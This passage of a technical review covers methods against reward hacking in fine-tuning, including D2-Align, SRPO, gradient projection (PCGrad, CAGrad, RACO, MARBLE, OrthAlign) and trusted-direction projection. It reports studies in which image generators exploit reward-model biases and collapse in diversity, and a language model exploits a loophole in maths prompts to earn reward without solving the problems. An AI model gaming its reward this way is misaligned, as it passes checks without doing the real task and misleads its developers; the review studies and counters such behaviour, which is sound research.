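Adding a multiple of b shifts every prompt's embedding by the same vector, whereas an orthogonal projection would subtract each embedding's own gloss component. Suppose one prompt's embedding has a gloss component of 0.4 and another's has 0.1. If b has a gloss component of −0.2, adding 2b brings the first to zero and the second to −0.3, so the reward now penalises gloss for the second prompt. A fixed shift removes a bias exactly only if the bias is equally strong for all prompts.

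Normalisation changes how much b counts. If b is at right angles to e, the guided embedding points exactly along e + 2b. If b is much longer than e, e+ and e− point in nearly opposite directions along b, and the prompt has almost no effect on the reward.

### Why would raising the reward reduce reward hacking?

The first stage trains b to raise the scores of the frozen generator's pictures, which seems an odd way to prevent inflated scores. Chen and colleagues argue that b corrects the reward model's biases and so suppresses the extra points for glossy pictures. But the first-stage loss contains only the frozen generator's pictures and the reward model's scores for them, with no human ratings or measure of gloss.

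The equations suggest another explanation, though this is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not make. Without normalisation, the average guided reward depends on b only through the dot product of b with the average picture embedding, so moving b towards that average raises the reward fastest. With normalisation, b moves towards whatever the pictures share but the guided embeddings still lack. In the second stage, pictures would then score higher for resembling the base model's usual output. On this reading, b is an anchor to the base model, somewhat like a KL penalty that acts along a single direction.

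For example, suppose the axes are prompt match, gloss and the base model's usual look. Let e be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let the embeddings be (0.6, 0, 0.8) for a usual picture and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for a glossy one. The original reward is 0.48 for the usual picture and 0.96 for the glossy one. If b is half the usual picture's embedding, e + 2b is (1.4, 0.6, 0.8), and the scores become 1.48 for the usual picture and 1.32 for the glossy one.

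The gloss entry is still 0.6, so the bias remains. The glossy picture loses because it lacks the usual look. An anchor penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. A picture that matched the prompt perfectly but had none of the usual look, (1, 0, 0), would also lose to the usual picture, with a score of 1.40, although it beat that picture under the original reward.

If this reading is right, there is also a limit to what the method can fix. FLUX.1-dev's own pictures often look artificial, as the human grades in the SRPO study showed. A vector learned from those pictures could prevent training from adding more gloss, but nothing in it would push training to remove the gloss already there.

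### Preference mode collapse

Chen and colleagues developed D2-Align mainly to prevent preference mode collapse, which they define as a form of reward hacking in which a generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. For instance, every portrait might have nearly the same face, or every scene the same bright lighting, even when the prompts ask for something else. Each picture may look fine on its own, so judging pictures one at a time can miss the problem.

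Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of diversity. The prompts name the variation they want, such as one of 27 art styles or one of 18 tonal properties like "dimly lit". Each kind has its own measure:

- Identity Divergence Score (IDS): a face-recognition network turns each generated face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine between pairs of faces. Lower is better.
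- Artistic Style Coverage (ASC): each generated picture retrieves the real painting closest to it in style. The score estimates what share of a collection of paintings the generator would eventually retrieve, divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. Higher is better.
- Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI): an object detector draws boxes around the objects in several pictures made from the same prompt. The score is one minus the average overlap between matched boxes. Higher is better.
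- Photographic Variance Score (PVS): the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures, added together. Higher is better.

Only SDI compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other three mostly measure whether different prompts get different results, which is close to measuring how well the generator follows instructions. But SDI divides the total overlap by the larger number of objects, so if one picture shows two boats and another shows four, their similarity can't exceed 0.5 even when the matched boats coincide exactly. A generator that miscounts will therefore seem more varied.

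### Diversity with one reward and with two

Chen and colleagues retrained all the methods on FLUX.1-dev, first with HPS v2.1 alone and then with HPS v2.1 and CLIP.

| Model | Training rewards | IDS (lower is better) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
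| SRPO | HPS | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | HPS | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D2-Align | HPS and CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

Training on HPS alone with Flow-GRPO reduced the generator's style coverage by three quarters and its tonal variation by more than half. Adding CLIP recovered much of both. Both GRPO methods then produced more varied faces than the base model, but a narrower range of styles, layouts and tones. D2-Align did better than the base model on all four measures, both with HPS alone and with CLIP added.

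The quality scores below are for the two directional methods.

| Model | Training rewards | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.240 | 6.417 | 0.315 | 0.663 |
| SRPO | HPS | 0.296 | 1.533 | 0.241 | 6.614 | 0.302 | 0.623 |
| D2-Align | HPS | 0.343 | 1.771 | 0.246 | 6.450 | 0.323 | 0.636 |
| SRPO | HPS and CLIP | 0.310 | 1.616 | 0.240 | 6.394 | 0.309 | 0.659 |
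| D2-Align | HPS and CLIP | 0.314 | 1.762 | 0.246 | 6.671 | 0.328 | 0.660 |

Trained on HPS alone, D2-Align raised ImageReward, PickScore and the CLIP score, but GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.636. Directional correction also benefited from a second reward. Adding CLIP brought GenEval back to 0.660 and left diversity almost unchanged, but nearly all of the gain in HPS disappeared.

Two of the runs happened to finish with the same scores on HPS (0.343) and GenEval (0.636), which allows a closer comparison between mixing rewards and correcting one. Flow-GRPO was trained on HPS and CLIP, and D2-Align on HPS alone. The D2-Align model had nearly twice the style coverage (0.253 against 0.133), more tonal variation (0.412 against 0.316) and a slightly higher ImageReward. The corrected reward may not explain the whole gap, because the runs also used different training algorithms, with 300 steps for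 Flow-GRPO and 20 for D2-Align.

### How SRPO fared

This comparison is useful for judging SRPO because a competing method's developers ran it, rather than SRPO's own. With HPS alone, SRPO produced more varied pictures than either GRPO method on all four measures, and more varied pictures than the base model on every measure except tone. A fixed push towards realism would plausibly narrow the range of tones, since some prompts ask for unrealistic ones, such as neon colours.

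SRPO's pictures followed prompts less well than the base model's. GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.623 and the CLIP score from 0.315 to 0.302. This drop is what the formulas would suggest, because SRPO's subtraction cancels the reward for matching the prompt, whereas D2-Align keeps it. When CLIP supplied a separate reward for matching the prompt, SRPO's GenEval score recovered to 0.659, but its faces became more alike than the base model's.

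The ImageReward score fell from 1.670 to 1.533, whereas Shen and colleagues had measured almost no change. The two groups used different prompts and separate training runs, and either could explain the disagreement. SRPO had the highest aesthetic score, 6.614, of the methods trained on HPS alone.

### What human judges preferred

Chen and colleagues also ran two blind studies with 20 evaluators. In the first, each evaluator saw pictures from FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, SRPO and D2-Align for 100 prompts and chose the best. The evaluators preferred D2-Align overall in 48.2% of the choices, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Even if the evaluators always agreed, leaving only 100 independent choices, the margin over 20% would be more than five standard errors.

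D2-Align won 52.2% of the choices for matching the prompt and 61.7% for preserving detail, where SRPO came second with 16.5%. It won only 29.0% for natural and harmonious colours. If b had mainly removed HPS's bias toward reddish, over-saturated pictures, one would expect a large lead on colour. The modest result fits better with the idea that b keeps the generator near its starting point.

SRPO did poorly on detail here, whereas Shen and colleagues' annotators saw a large improvement. The tasks were different. Shen and colleagues asked for separate grades, including one for realism, while voters here chose only the best of five pictures. The prompts here also included anime scenes and a Studio Ghibli logo, for which realism is no advantage.

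In the second study, people looked at 80 sets of DivGenBench pictures and chose the model that best showed the requested variety without repeating itself. They chose D2-Align most often for all four kinds of diversity. It received 37.3% of the choices for style and 35.2% for faces, compared with about 23% for SRPO in each. For tone, D2-Align received 33.7%, FLUX.1-dev 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. People therefore noticed the loss of tonal variety that PVS had measured, but they saw a much smaller difference between D2-Align and the untrained FLUX.1-dev.

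### Does the learned vector do the work?

Chen and colleagues compared the full method with a variant that replaced b with hand-picked words such as "realistic" and another that had no correction. The learned vector did better than both on every measure they plotted. This is the most direct evidence that a learned direction can do better than a written one. However, the hand-picked words stood for fidelity and aesthetics in general, so that variant is closer to SRPO's simpler one-prompt version than to its subtraction of opposed prompts.

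They also tried b from different points in the first stage and found that its benefit became reliable after about 2,000 steps. Of the scale values they tested in the second stage, 1.5 gave the best results on HPS and PickScore.

As a stronger test, Chen and colleagues took the finished vector b and used the guided reward in DanceGRPO, a different training method, without changing its other settings.

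| Model | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP | GenEval | IDS (lower is better) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.315 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 1.664 | 0.293 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with b | 0.319 | 1.677 | 0.311 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Under GRPO, a correction that only shrank the reward would have had no effect, so the vector must have changed which pictures scored well relative to others for the same prompt. The result also can't come from D2-Align's short training, because both runs used the same algorithm.

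The results in the table fit the anchor interpretation quite well. Adding b removed more than 80% of the gain in HPS and recovered more than 80% of the loss in GenEval. ImageReward, the CLIP score and the variety of faces all ended close to the base model's values. Stopping a DanceGRPO run early or using a strong KL penalty might have given much the same results.

But b made styles, layouts and tones more varied than the base model's, which an anchor alone would not do. An anchor also would not explain why D2-Align itself raised ImageReward by 0.1. The gains may arise because b holds the generator back in only one direction, while the original reward still trains it to match prompts. Better prompt matching would raise most of the DivGenBench scores, since the prompts explicitly specify variety. Anchoring is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Learning b from real photographs,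 or from another generator's pictures, would test for anchoring directly, because if b acts as an anchor, the trained model should drift towards those pictures instead.

A comparison at equal reward would help too. *iADD* (2026) reports one for a different method, measuring diversity with reward held at 0.38 and reward with diversity held at 1.285, so that a method can't look diverse merely because it has trained less. In that test, a KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking but gave a worse balance of reward and diversity than the paper's own method without the penalty.

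### Does bias cause the collapse?

Chen and colleagues attribute preference mode collapse to over-optimisation along the reward model's biases, but diversity can also fall under a reward without such biases. In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, whose fixed rules do not reward gloss. Diversity, measured as the average perceptual distance between 12 pictures for the same prompt, fell from 0.339 to 0.149 while the GenEval score rose from 0.654 to 0.946. On prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, the generator settled on plain white backgrounds, which make objects easier to count.

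In their simplified account, a small bias is enough to cause collapse. At each round, training multiplies the probability of each kind of picture by exp(η × its average reward), where η sets the strength, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose two equally good styles start equally common and their average rewards differ by 0.1. With η = 1, the favoured style is about 20 times as common after 30 rounds. Removing one large bias would leave many small preferences like this for training to amplify.

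In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the form of the update. They show that a policy-gradient step moves the generator towards a target distribution, in which high-scoring pictures are more common than before, by reducing a KL divergence averaged over the generator's own pictures. This divergence heavily penalises producing pictures that are rare in the target but barely penalises missing some of the target's good regions. Training can therefore concentrate on one high-scoring region and neglect others.

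Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward when the random noise in a generation step produces a large change in the features that a vision model extracts from the picture. It needs no direction in the reward model's text space. On FLUX.1-dev trained with PickScore, a diversity measure fell from 0.70 to 0.54 under plain Flow-GRPO, to 0.61 with a KL penalty, and to 0.66 with a small bonus. The small bonus also gave a higher ImageReward than plain Flow-GRPO, 1.446 against 1.375. With a larger bonus, diversity rose to 0.78, above its starting level, and ImageReward was 1.340, lower than under plain Flow-GRPO but higher than the 1.089 measured before training.

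Bao and colleagues instead repair a generator that has already collapsed. They make pairs of pictures from the same prompt and noise. Every third step is handled by the original model for one picture and by the trained model without the prompt for the other. Further training usually favours the higher-scoring picture, but when the reward is PickScore, at least half of the favoured pictures must be ones the original model helped make. After 50 training steps, this recovered 57% of the diversity lost to training on PickScore and 43% of the diversity lost to training on GenEval. They report that the repair kept 98.9% of the PickScore reward, but it gave up about 14% of the gain over the starting score.

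They also point out that methods such as D2-Align depend on the reward model's architecture. For example, ImageReward's score isn't a plain dot product, and GenEval has no text embedding to shift.

### Flattening the reward instead

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. They argue that a generator can likewise make small changes that raise the score steeply without improving the picture. Their method, reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning (RSA-FT), needs neither control words nor a learned vector.

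Their method replaces each picture's score with the lowest score among its close neighbours. Suppose one picture scores 0.40 but drops to 0.30 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.36 and never drops below 0.35. The original reward favours the first and the flattened reward favours the second. Searching all neighbours would be too slow, so the method takes one small step, of length ρ, in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

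flattened reward ≈ reward of (picture − ρ × gradient / length of gradient)

For small ρ, this is roughly the original reward minus ρ times the length of the gradient, so it penalises steepness. RSA-FT also shifts the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, calculates the update there and applies it to the original parameters.

The formula also implies that if the reward rose equally steeply with saturation for every picture, flattening would subtract the same amount from every score and leave the bias intact. RSA-FT should therefore work best against narrow spikes in the reward. SRPO and D2-Align target broad preferences, so the two approaches could be complementary.

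Kim and Sim trained four generators with HPS as the reward. Each cell below lists the scores before training, after ordinary training and after RSA-FT.

| Generator and training method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | 23.57 / 24.93 / 32.02 | 20.55 / 20.21 / 21.53 | −0.069 / 0.032 / 0.528 |
| SDXL, DRTune | 28.92 / 32.36 / 33.74 | 22.56 / 22.78 / 22.94 | 0.921 / 1.095 / 1.208 |
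| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | 30.48 / 31.31 / 31.86 | 22.40 / 22.33 / 22.41 | 1.123 / 1.162 / 1.212 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DRTune | 29.76 / 29.99 / 30.25 | 22.51 / 22.59 / 22.67 | 0.906 / 0.926 / 0.961 |

RSA-FT raised the training reward and the two other scores, whereas adding b to DanceGRPO lowered the training reward. The gains on FLUX.1-dev were small. RSA-FT doesn't seem to work simply by keeping the generator close to its starting point. Kim and Sim used a statistic called FID to measure the distance between pictures from the original and trained models. RSA-FT reduced this distance from 76 to 49 with the training method ReFL, but increased it slightly, from 89 to 93, with DRTune.

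The evidence for the mechanism is less convincing. During training, PickScore tended to fall as the reward became steeper, with a correlation of −0.80. But two quantities that both drift over a training run often correlate even if neither affects the other. The main results also rely on scores from other reward models. Kim and Sim added a study with 17 people but describe it as too small for definitive conclusions. They did not measure how much outputs vary for the same prompt or compare RSA-FT with SRPO or D2-Align.

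They combined it with reweighting by using DRTune on a weighted sum of HPS, PickScore and an aesthetic score, and flattening the total. Flattening raised ImageReward from 1.192 to 1.268. Adding the aesthetic score to the other two rewards lowered ImageReward from 1.217 to 1.192 without flattening, but raised it slightly, from 1.259 to 1.268, with flattening.

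## Does it help to project the model's updates instead of its rewards?

A reward affects a model only through its gradient, so developers can correct the gradients and leave the rewards unchanged. Unlike SRPO and D2-Align, correcting gradients also works with rewards that have no text embedding, such as GenEval.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

The best-known method is PCGrad, which dates from 2020. Its inventors designed it for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, describe how it works. PCGrad takes the dot product of each pair of gradients. If it is negative, a step along one gradient would set back the other objective, so PCGrad removes the conflicting component:

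corrected g1 = g1 − (g1 · g2 / squared length of g2) × g2

It corrects g2 in the same way, using the original g1, and adds the results. If the dot product is zero or positive, it changes nothing.

Suppose the gradients of two rewards are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, so they conflict. Adding them gives an update of (3, 1). For a small step, the change in each reward is proportional to the dot product of the update with that reward's gradient. The first reward therefore rises by 12 units and the second falls by 2.

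PCGrad changes (4, 0) to (2, 2) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1). The new update is (2, 3), which raises the first reward by 8 units and the second by 1. The first reward now improves more slowly, but the second no longer falls.

"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning", which introduced PCGrad, argues that conflicts between tasks' gradients slow training badly when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the combined loss curves sharply along the update. A large step then helps the dominant task less than the gradients predict and harms the others more.

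### What this leaves in place

The corrected update (2, 3) is also 1.25 times the first original gradient plus 3 times the second. PCGrad only adds positive multiples of the original gradients, so each update is a weighted sum of them, with positive weights that change from step to step depending on the gradients' angles and lengths. In this sense, PCGrad is a form of reweighting, even though it uses projection.

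Like any reweighting with positive weights, PCGrad can't remove a bias that the rewards share. Suppose a third parameter makes pictures glossier, and both rewards rise equally with gloss, with gradients of (4, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Their plain sum is (3, 1, 2). PCGrad gives about (2.7, 2, 3.2), so the push towards gloss grows by more than half. The projection reduces the conflict between the two gradients, but they don't conflict on gloss.

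PCGrad can also stop in the wrong place. If two rewards' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and training stops, even if the user cares much more about one reward than the other. Training on a weighted sum of the rewards would continue until the weighted gradients cancelled out.

CAGrad (Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent), from 2021, addresses this by staying close to the average gradient. Within a ball around the average, it picks the update that maximizes the smallest gain across the objectives. The ball's radius is c times the length of the average gradient, where c is a setting between 0 and 1. With the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the average is (1.5, 0.5), which raises the first reward by 6 units and lowers the second by 1. With c = 0.5, CAGrad's update is about (0.94, 1.06), which raises them by 3.8 and 0.1. This too is a positive combination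 of the original gradients.

### Do gradient methods beat well-chosen weights?

If these methods amount to changing the weights during training, a fair test compares them with carefully tuned fixed weights. Two groups did this in 2022, and both found little benefit from the gradient methods.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates for each share, training 54 models to map the trade-off. PCGrad and several other gradient methods reached the same front as the fixed weights. One of them, MGDA (Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm), uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods barely changed during training.

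When Romanian, which had far less training data, replaced Chinese, one fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The gradient methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did worse.

Xin and colleagues suspect that poor tuning of the baselines explains many earlier successes. Slightly changing their coarse grid of learning rates affected the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Gradient methods also slow training. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut the speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With fixed task weights, a model four times as deep ran at about the same speed and did better on both languages.

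Kurin and colleagues tested an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum of the losses. Once they added standard techniques against overfitting, such as early stopping, no gradient method consistently beat it in supervised learning or on a reinforcement learning benchmark. They suggest that gradient methods help partly because they also reduce overfitting.

The two papers disagree about whether the weights matter. Xin and colleagues found that they mattered on a dataset of street scenes where one task's loss was about ten times the other's. Most of the best models there were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss.

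Neither paper studied rewards learned from human preferences, which a model can exploit during training. Xin and colleagues also left open whether their result would hold for reinforcement learning.

### Later tests on language models

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives a reason to expect an advantage from working with updates. In its toy problem, two objectives share the same best point, but one is much steeper. Training with equal weights took 1,201 steps to reach that point, while the paper's method took 265. The method divides each objective's gradient by that objective's current loss before calculating the weights, which favours objectives that still have far to go. Ordinary MGDA gave nearly all its weight to the objective it had already satisfied and stalled.

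The advantage almost disappeared on a real model. They trained Gemma-2-2b-it for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, using DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with strong reference answers. On each objective, their method's win rate minus its loss rate was only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with equal weights. In overall quality, theirs was the only method to gain a statistically significant amount over the starting model (2.3 points). Equal weights were the only fixed weights they tried.

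Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in mathematics. Four of them, including MGDA, worked on gradients. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, these four and the plain weighted sum all improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum had this problem. The gradient methods therefore improved on the plain weighted sum with that model, but so did methods that adjusted only the reward weights.

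They also found that one objective can decline even when the gradients do not strongly conflict, so PCGrad would do little in such cases. Their method, COVER, tracks the covariance between each reward and the training signal, and raises a reward's weight when this covariance gets too low. On the Qwen2.5 model, COVER reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the plain weighted sum, without computing separate gradients.

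An industrial test shows why it matters to test the projection on its own. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages. Their method ranks the objectives, then removes each gradient's components along the gradients of higher-priority objectives. It also clamps the update to a range estimated from gradients for prompts with explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

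| Method | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with projection | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GRPO with clamp | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| GRPO with both | 93.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain came from the clamp. Projection alone did little, probably because in the equations it returns exactly the original update. The method separates the gradients into perpendicular directions, writes the original weighted sum in terms of those directions, and adds the parts back together. The small differences in the second row may therefore come from chance or from details of the code that the equations leave out.

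### Keeping to the user's weights

The best evidence for a gradient method comes from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents RACO. RACO adapts CAGrad to DPO, replacing the average gradient with one that uses the user's weights. It then adds a correction towards the objectives that are doing worst.

In early tests, this correction often favoured the objective that the user cared about less. RACO therefore caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for it. For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the cap changes coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.2, so the less important objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. But RACO then rescales the correction to a fixed length, so the cap has no effect if the correction consists entirely of one objective's gradient. The less important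 objective can therefore still dominate the correction, although c limits how far the update can move.

Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, any point RACO settles on is also a stationary point of the user's weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. RACO therefore has the same goal as the weighted sum. But the loss of a large neural network has many stationary points, and RACO may reach a better one or get there sooner.

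The main test trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries that were good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. The experiment compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, another weighting method, at five pairs of weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the other methods generally improved the favoured objective and made the other worse, while RACO improved both. RACO's Pareto front lay outside those of the other methods for both language models.

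This is a stronger test than a comparison with equal weights alone, because it covers a range of trade-offs. However, RACO had an extra setting to tune, c, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model. In addition, the scores for this task measured how strongly each model preferred the better or shorter summary in existing pairs, rather than the quality of the summaries it wrote.

In a second task, models had to be both helpful and harmless, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79% depending on the model, the weights and the competing method. It won most comparisons in every setting where helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, but lost in some settings where that weight was lower.

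### Balancing five rewards in an image generator

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARBLE*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, GenEval and the legibility of text in pictures. Some of these scores are often irrelevant to a given picture. A picture of a cat, for instance, may contain no text to read. The researchers argue that adding all the scores together dilutes the useful ones.

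MARBLE normalises each reward separately, computes a gradient for each and rescales the gradients to the same length. It then uses MGDA to find the weights. With only two rewards, the weights would always be one half each, so the calculation matters only for three or more. To save time, MARBLE recalculates the weights only every tenth step, smooths them and reuses them in between.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with their training algorithm, a weighted sum of the gradients equals the gradient of a weighted sum of the advantages. Until it recalculates the weights, MARBLE therefore trains on an ordinary weighted sum of separately normalised rewards.

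| Method | GenEval | Legibility | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 | 1.16 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 | 1.45 |
| MARBLE, new weights every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.301 | 1.17 |
| MARBLE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.355 | 1.52 |

Separate normalisation with equal weights achieved more than 80% of MARBLE's gains in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, and all of its gain in PickScore. It did worse on GenEval and legibility, which are harder to learn. MARBLE corrected this by often raising GenEval's weight to about 0.3. Fixed weights of that size might have worked as well, but the experiments didn't test unequal fixed weights with separate normalisation. The only unequal mixture doubled the weights on GenEval and legibility in the plain weighted sum.

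The third row gives some reason to doubt that balancing gradients helps. Recalculating the weights at every step uses the most up-to-date gradients, but it did no better than the plain sum on the three preference scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise, since weights computed from a single batch of pictures fluctuate a lot.

They also report that the plain sum worked against at least one reward in 80% of batches, but that is only four batches out of five.

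Twenty people rated the quality of 30 pictures from each of three models on a scale of 1 to 5. MARBLE averaged 4.41, a hand-tuned schedule that trained on the rewards in turn averaged 3.58, and the plain weighted sum averaged 2.79. The study is small, but the gap between MARBLE and the plain sum is large, so MARBLE's higher scores probably reflect better pictures. The study did not include separate normalisation with equal weights, which would have been the more useful comparison.

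### Keeping each preference in its own directions

An update can leave the cone of the current gradients if the projection uses information beyond those gradients. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the record of earlier training. It trains a language model on one preference at a time, starting with harmlessness, and tries to stop each new stage from undoing the earlier ones.

After training for the first preference, OrthAlign uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the matrix changed along them. Training for the next preference may use only directions along which the matrix hardly changed. For example, if harmlessness training changed the matrix mainly along the first of three directions, OrthAlign would turn a helpfulness gradient of (2, 3, 1) into (0, 3, 1). It allows as many directions as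 it can without changing the harmlessness reward by more than a set tolerance.

The table compares OrthAlign with ordinary DPO after training for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The last two stages use the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 datasets. All scores are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
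| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 | 72.9 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 73.5 |

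Nearly all the improvement is in harmlessness, the first preference in the sequence. Helpfulness rose in two cases and fell in two, and truthfulness hardly changed. OrthAlign therefore seems to protect early training from later training, as its design suggests.

OrthAlign's headline result is an average gain of 13.96% over the best competing methods. In the full results, its average score is 3.0 to 5.8 points above the strongest competitor's. The 13.96% figure looks closer to the gain in the sum of the three scores, which Lin and colleagues put at 9.1 to 17.5 points. The competitors include model merging and other ways of training on several preferences, but the main comparison omits PCGrad and CAGrad.

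Perpendicular updates also don't guarantee independent behaviour. When Lin and colleagues widened the space for helpfulness training from 12 directions to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%. Their theory doesn't rule this out, because it puts an upper limit on the change in a safety score where higher is better. Taken literally, this limits how much safety can improve but not how much it can fall.

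OrthAlign also does not remove a shared bias. If the annotators for both harmlessness and helpfulness preferred confident answers, the second stage could learn that preference again through different parameters.

### Keeping updates close to clean training

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used projection to counter reward hacking itself. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They used only one reward, so they had no conflicting gradients to reconcile.

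They first noticed that exploiting the loophole changed the direction of training. In a clean run, the main directions of the parameter changes at steps 20 and 80 had a similarity of about 0.8. In a run that exploited the loophole, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. This doesn't show that the change of direction caused the hacking, since learning any new trick could change the direction.

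Trusted-direction projection begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. It applies singular value decomposition to the resulting parameter changes and keeps the top K directions, where K is the rank. During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of each gradient outside these trusted directions, then multiplies each remaining component by its direction's share of the sum of the K singular values. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so a gradient with components of 4 and 4 along the trusted directions and 10 outside them becomes 3 and 1 along those directions and 0 outside them.

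Under ordinary training, the reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned the loophole. With projection at rank 5 or 10, the model had not started exploiting the loophole by step 200. At rank 1, the reward did not reach about 0.9 within 400 steps. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
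| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization only slightly delayed the collapse here. Both methods discourage steep or unstable solutions, much as RSA-FT does for image generators.

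The difference after two epochs is striking, but Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers only one small model and one loophole. The batch size implies that two epochs took roughly 190 steps, so the table doesn't show what happened to true reward later in training. The projection also makes each gradient much smaller, which could slow the discovery of a loophole whichever directions are used. Projecting onto the same number of random directions, with the same shrinkage, would show how much of the effect comes from the clean data.

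The method also needs data without the fault. Such data is easy to get when the fault is a known loophole in some mathematics prompts. It would be harder to get for HPS's bias towards glossy pictures, because a developer would need examples that teach the generator to make better pictures without making them glossier.

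## Does removing one bias stop the exploitation or move it elsewhere?

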